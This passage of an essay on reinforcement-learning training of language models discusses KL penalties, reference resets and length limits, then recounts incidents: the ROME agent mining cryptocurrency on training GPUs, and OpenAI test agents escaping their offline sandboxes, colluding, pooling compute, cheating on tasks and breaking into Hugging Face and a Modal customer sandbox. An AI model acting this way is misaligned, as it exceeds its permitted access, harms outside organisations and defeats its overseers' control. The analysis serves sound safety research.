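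Some researchers object that the KL penalty holds back learning. It is heaviest on tokens that the reference model rarely uses, and *CARE-RFT* (2026) argues that this keeps a model away from the unusual steps where it might find new ways of reasoning. In the paper's experiments, models improved more on a mathematics test without the penalty, but the penalty preserved their factual accuracy and their calibration (how well their confidence matched how often they were right).

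*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best strength of the KL penalty varies by subject, and that in mathematics a weak penalty, or none, can work better. *DeepTool* (2026), a method for training models to reason between tool calls, includes a KL penalty in its formula but sets the coefficient to zero.

A stronger penalty sometimes works better. When DeepSeek trained a model to judge other models' answers, it tried coefficients of 0, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.08, and found that 0.08 was the most stable. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that when the coefficient was too small, the model tended to collapse on some parts of the tests, including those on chat and harmlessness. DeepSeek published this work three months after R1-Zero and used a coefficient 80 times as large, so its published coefficients have not steadily declined.

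The same coefficient can also have different effects in different runs, because training programs only estimate the divergence. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.1 under the reference model and 0.001 under the trained model. When the token appears in a sample, the usual estimate pushes its probability back up with a weight of 99 times the coefficient. *DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects the estimate, which reduces the weight to 4.6 times the coefficient (4.6 is the natural logarithm of 100). According to the paper, the oversized weights cause noisy updates and unstable training. Some developers may therefore have dropped the penalty because a poor estimate made it work badly, rather than because it kept the model too close to the reference model.

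On the robustness reading, the penalty should be weaker where the developer trusts the reward more. Mathematics fits this, since a program can check the answer. DeepSeek also guarded against bad rewards by avoiding neural reward models for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks, because models learn to exploit them. In the last stage of training R1, its successor, DeepSeek used rewards based on human preferences for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use can lead to the same problem. But the model that needed a coefficient of 0.08 also learned from rule-based rewards, so trust in the reward doesn't explain every penalty setting.

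### Resetting the reference model

A developer can also keep the penalty and change the reference model that serves as the default. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, keeps the penalty in long training runs because it maintains variety in the model's answers and reduces overfitting to spurious rewards. But as the model moves away from its reference, the penalty increasingly dominates the training objective and the updates shrink. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that also covers later work, reports that training usually stalls after a few hundred steps for this reason.

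ProRL, an earlier NVIDIA method, solves this by periodically replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training. It also resets the optimiser, the part of the training program that uses past updates to adjust new ones. The model hasn't changed, but its divergence from the reference is now zero, so training can change it again with almost no penalty at first.

If training finds the best policy before each reset, m rounds give the same result as a single optimisation against the original reference with the coefficient divided by m. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) derives this for language models. By the same arithmetic, ten rounds at β = 1 produced the policy for β = 10 in the trap example.

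DeepSeek replaced R1-Zero's reference model every 400 steps over a run of 10,400 steps, or 26 rounds. If each round had reached its best policy, the penalty's coefficient, measured from the original model, would have been about 0.00004 instead of the published 0.001. The rounds were probably too short for that, so the model likely moved less than this figure implies. Still, the published coefficient greatly overstates how firmly the penalty tied the final model to the original.

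Resetting the reference can work better than weakening the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares resets with a penalty that keeps the original reference but divides the coefficient by the round number. Although both methods have the same best policy in every round in theory, the resets beat the shrinking penalty in practice, and both beat a fixed penalty. The paper's explanation is that a reset keeps the model close to the region where the reward model worked well in the previous round, whereas a weaker penalty around the original reference does not.

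This advantage depends on the previous round having ended somewhere good, because a reset also makes any harmful habit part of the default.

### Who sets the price of thinking

Developers also decide how long a model can think. DeepSeek initially limited R1-Zero's answers to 32,768 tokens and raised the limit to 65,536 after 8,200 training steps. Both answer length and performance then jumped. The reward depended only on whether an answer was correct and in the right format, so thinking longer within the limit carried no penalty. The model's answers had been getting longer throughout training, although nobody had told it to think longer.

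DeepSeek added a length penalty on reasoning and agent tasks for DeepSeek-V3.2. It then trained an experimental version, V3.2-Speciale, with a smaller length penalty to study the effects of longer thinking. A length penalty discourages deliberation more directly than the KL penalty does, because it depends on how much the model writes while working out an answer.

In all of these runs, the developers removed or weakened the penalty, moved the reference, or made it easier for the model to think longer. The reports do not describe a model making any of these changes itself. The models therefore became freer to leave their defaults because of choices about training, not because they gained compute. Developers who don't publish their methods may use different settings.

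### Mining on training hardware

An agent's behavior would match the theoretical incentive only if it obtained processing power and used it for its own thinking. Taking money, passwords or access to a computer is weaker evidence of that incentive, because these help with many goals even if thinking used no resources.

In one reported case, an agent diverted computing power to another use. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a team that used Alibaba's cloud service to train ROME, an agent for programming and other computer tasks. The cloud firewall flagged traffic from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and patterns that suggested cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an intruder. When the alerts continued, the team compared their times with the training records and found that they coincided with episodes in which the agent was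 running code.

The team reports that the agent opened a remote connection to an outside machine and used some of the available GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was part of the agent's tasks or needed to complete them. The mining took capacity away from training. Mining could pay for more compute later, but the team doesn't report the agent buying any, or using the diverted GPUs to think longer.

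The team calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. It doesn't report how many episodes or how much GPU time the incident involved, or compare the model with its version before reinforcement learning. ROME's training drew on over a million recorded attempts at tasks. At that scale, an action with a one-in-100,000 chance per attempt would occur about ten times even if the agent had no incentive to acquire compute. The incident shows that an agent can divert computing power without being asked, but not that having more compute to think with made it less cautious.

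### Agents that pooled their computing power

A July 2026 case at OpenAI is closer to the incentive described in theory. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It meant to keep the agents in these tests offline and, in most cases, separate from one another. The agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, and they broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the unauthorised messages let agents pool work and computing power across separate tests.

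Outside organisations examined part of the incident. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that attacked Hugging Face. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, took no payment from OpenAI for its assessment and focused mostly on 7 to 13 July.

The pooled computing power helped the agents with their tasks. A stuck agent could use another agent's discoveries without repeating the work, and some agents divided the work. But each agent was using the results of other agents' thinking, which is different from getting a faster processor for itself. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began when the models generalised from training in which it had allowed them to work together. In the earliest message it found, from May, an agent asked other agents for a missing file.

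One agent also took control of a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites a Modal executive as saying that OpenAI's system had accessed a customer's asset, so OpenAI isn't the only source for this access. The sandbox was running a related test, and the agent searched it for a solution to its own task. It found nothing useful, but it used the sandbox as a base for later attacks. The agent had gained computing capacity that nobody had given it, but the account doesn't describe it using that capacity to run more of its own reasoning.

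OpenAI also found that the agents that drove the incident used an extremely large amount of reasoning, and that as agents reasoned more, some tried riskier methods that were outside the limits of their task. If caution comes from the cost of thinking, we would expect agents to take more risks when they can think more. But the difficulty of the tasks could also explain both the extra reasoning and the riskier methods. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. An agent stuck on an apparently impossible task has reason to think for longer and to look for a way round the rules.

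The agents were also wrong about what would earn them a reward. Most had already got the correct answer by cheating, but they believed the test would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't, so continuing to attack Hugging Face didn't improve their scores. The extra reasoning made them more persistent but didn't correct this mistake.

In a later test by OpenAI, using the system prompt and software of the public version of ChatGPT reduced the model's tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some cases, without retraining. During the incident, some agents found the message board, recognised that others were attacking outside systems, and refused to join in.

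None of these accounts shows that an agent represented a cost per nat of thinking or sought computing power to lower that cost. They also cover only problems that developers noticed and chose to publish, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents take computing power. To test the theoretical incentive, researchers would have to give similar agents different costs of thinking and the same opportunity to obtain more compute, then compare how often they took it.

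### More running time

Longer tasks can make an agent riskier even if it never takes extra resources. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internally used model trained to work for long periods. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access until it had added new tests, training and monitoring. OpenAI explains that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The risk therefore adds up over a long task even if the agent never becomes less cautious.

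After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning. It also made more use of training that rewards a model for recognising a broken or impossible task and stopping safely. If a model can recognise such a task, the reward gives it a reason to stop even when it has no need to save compute.
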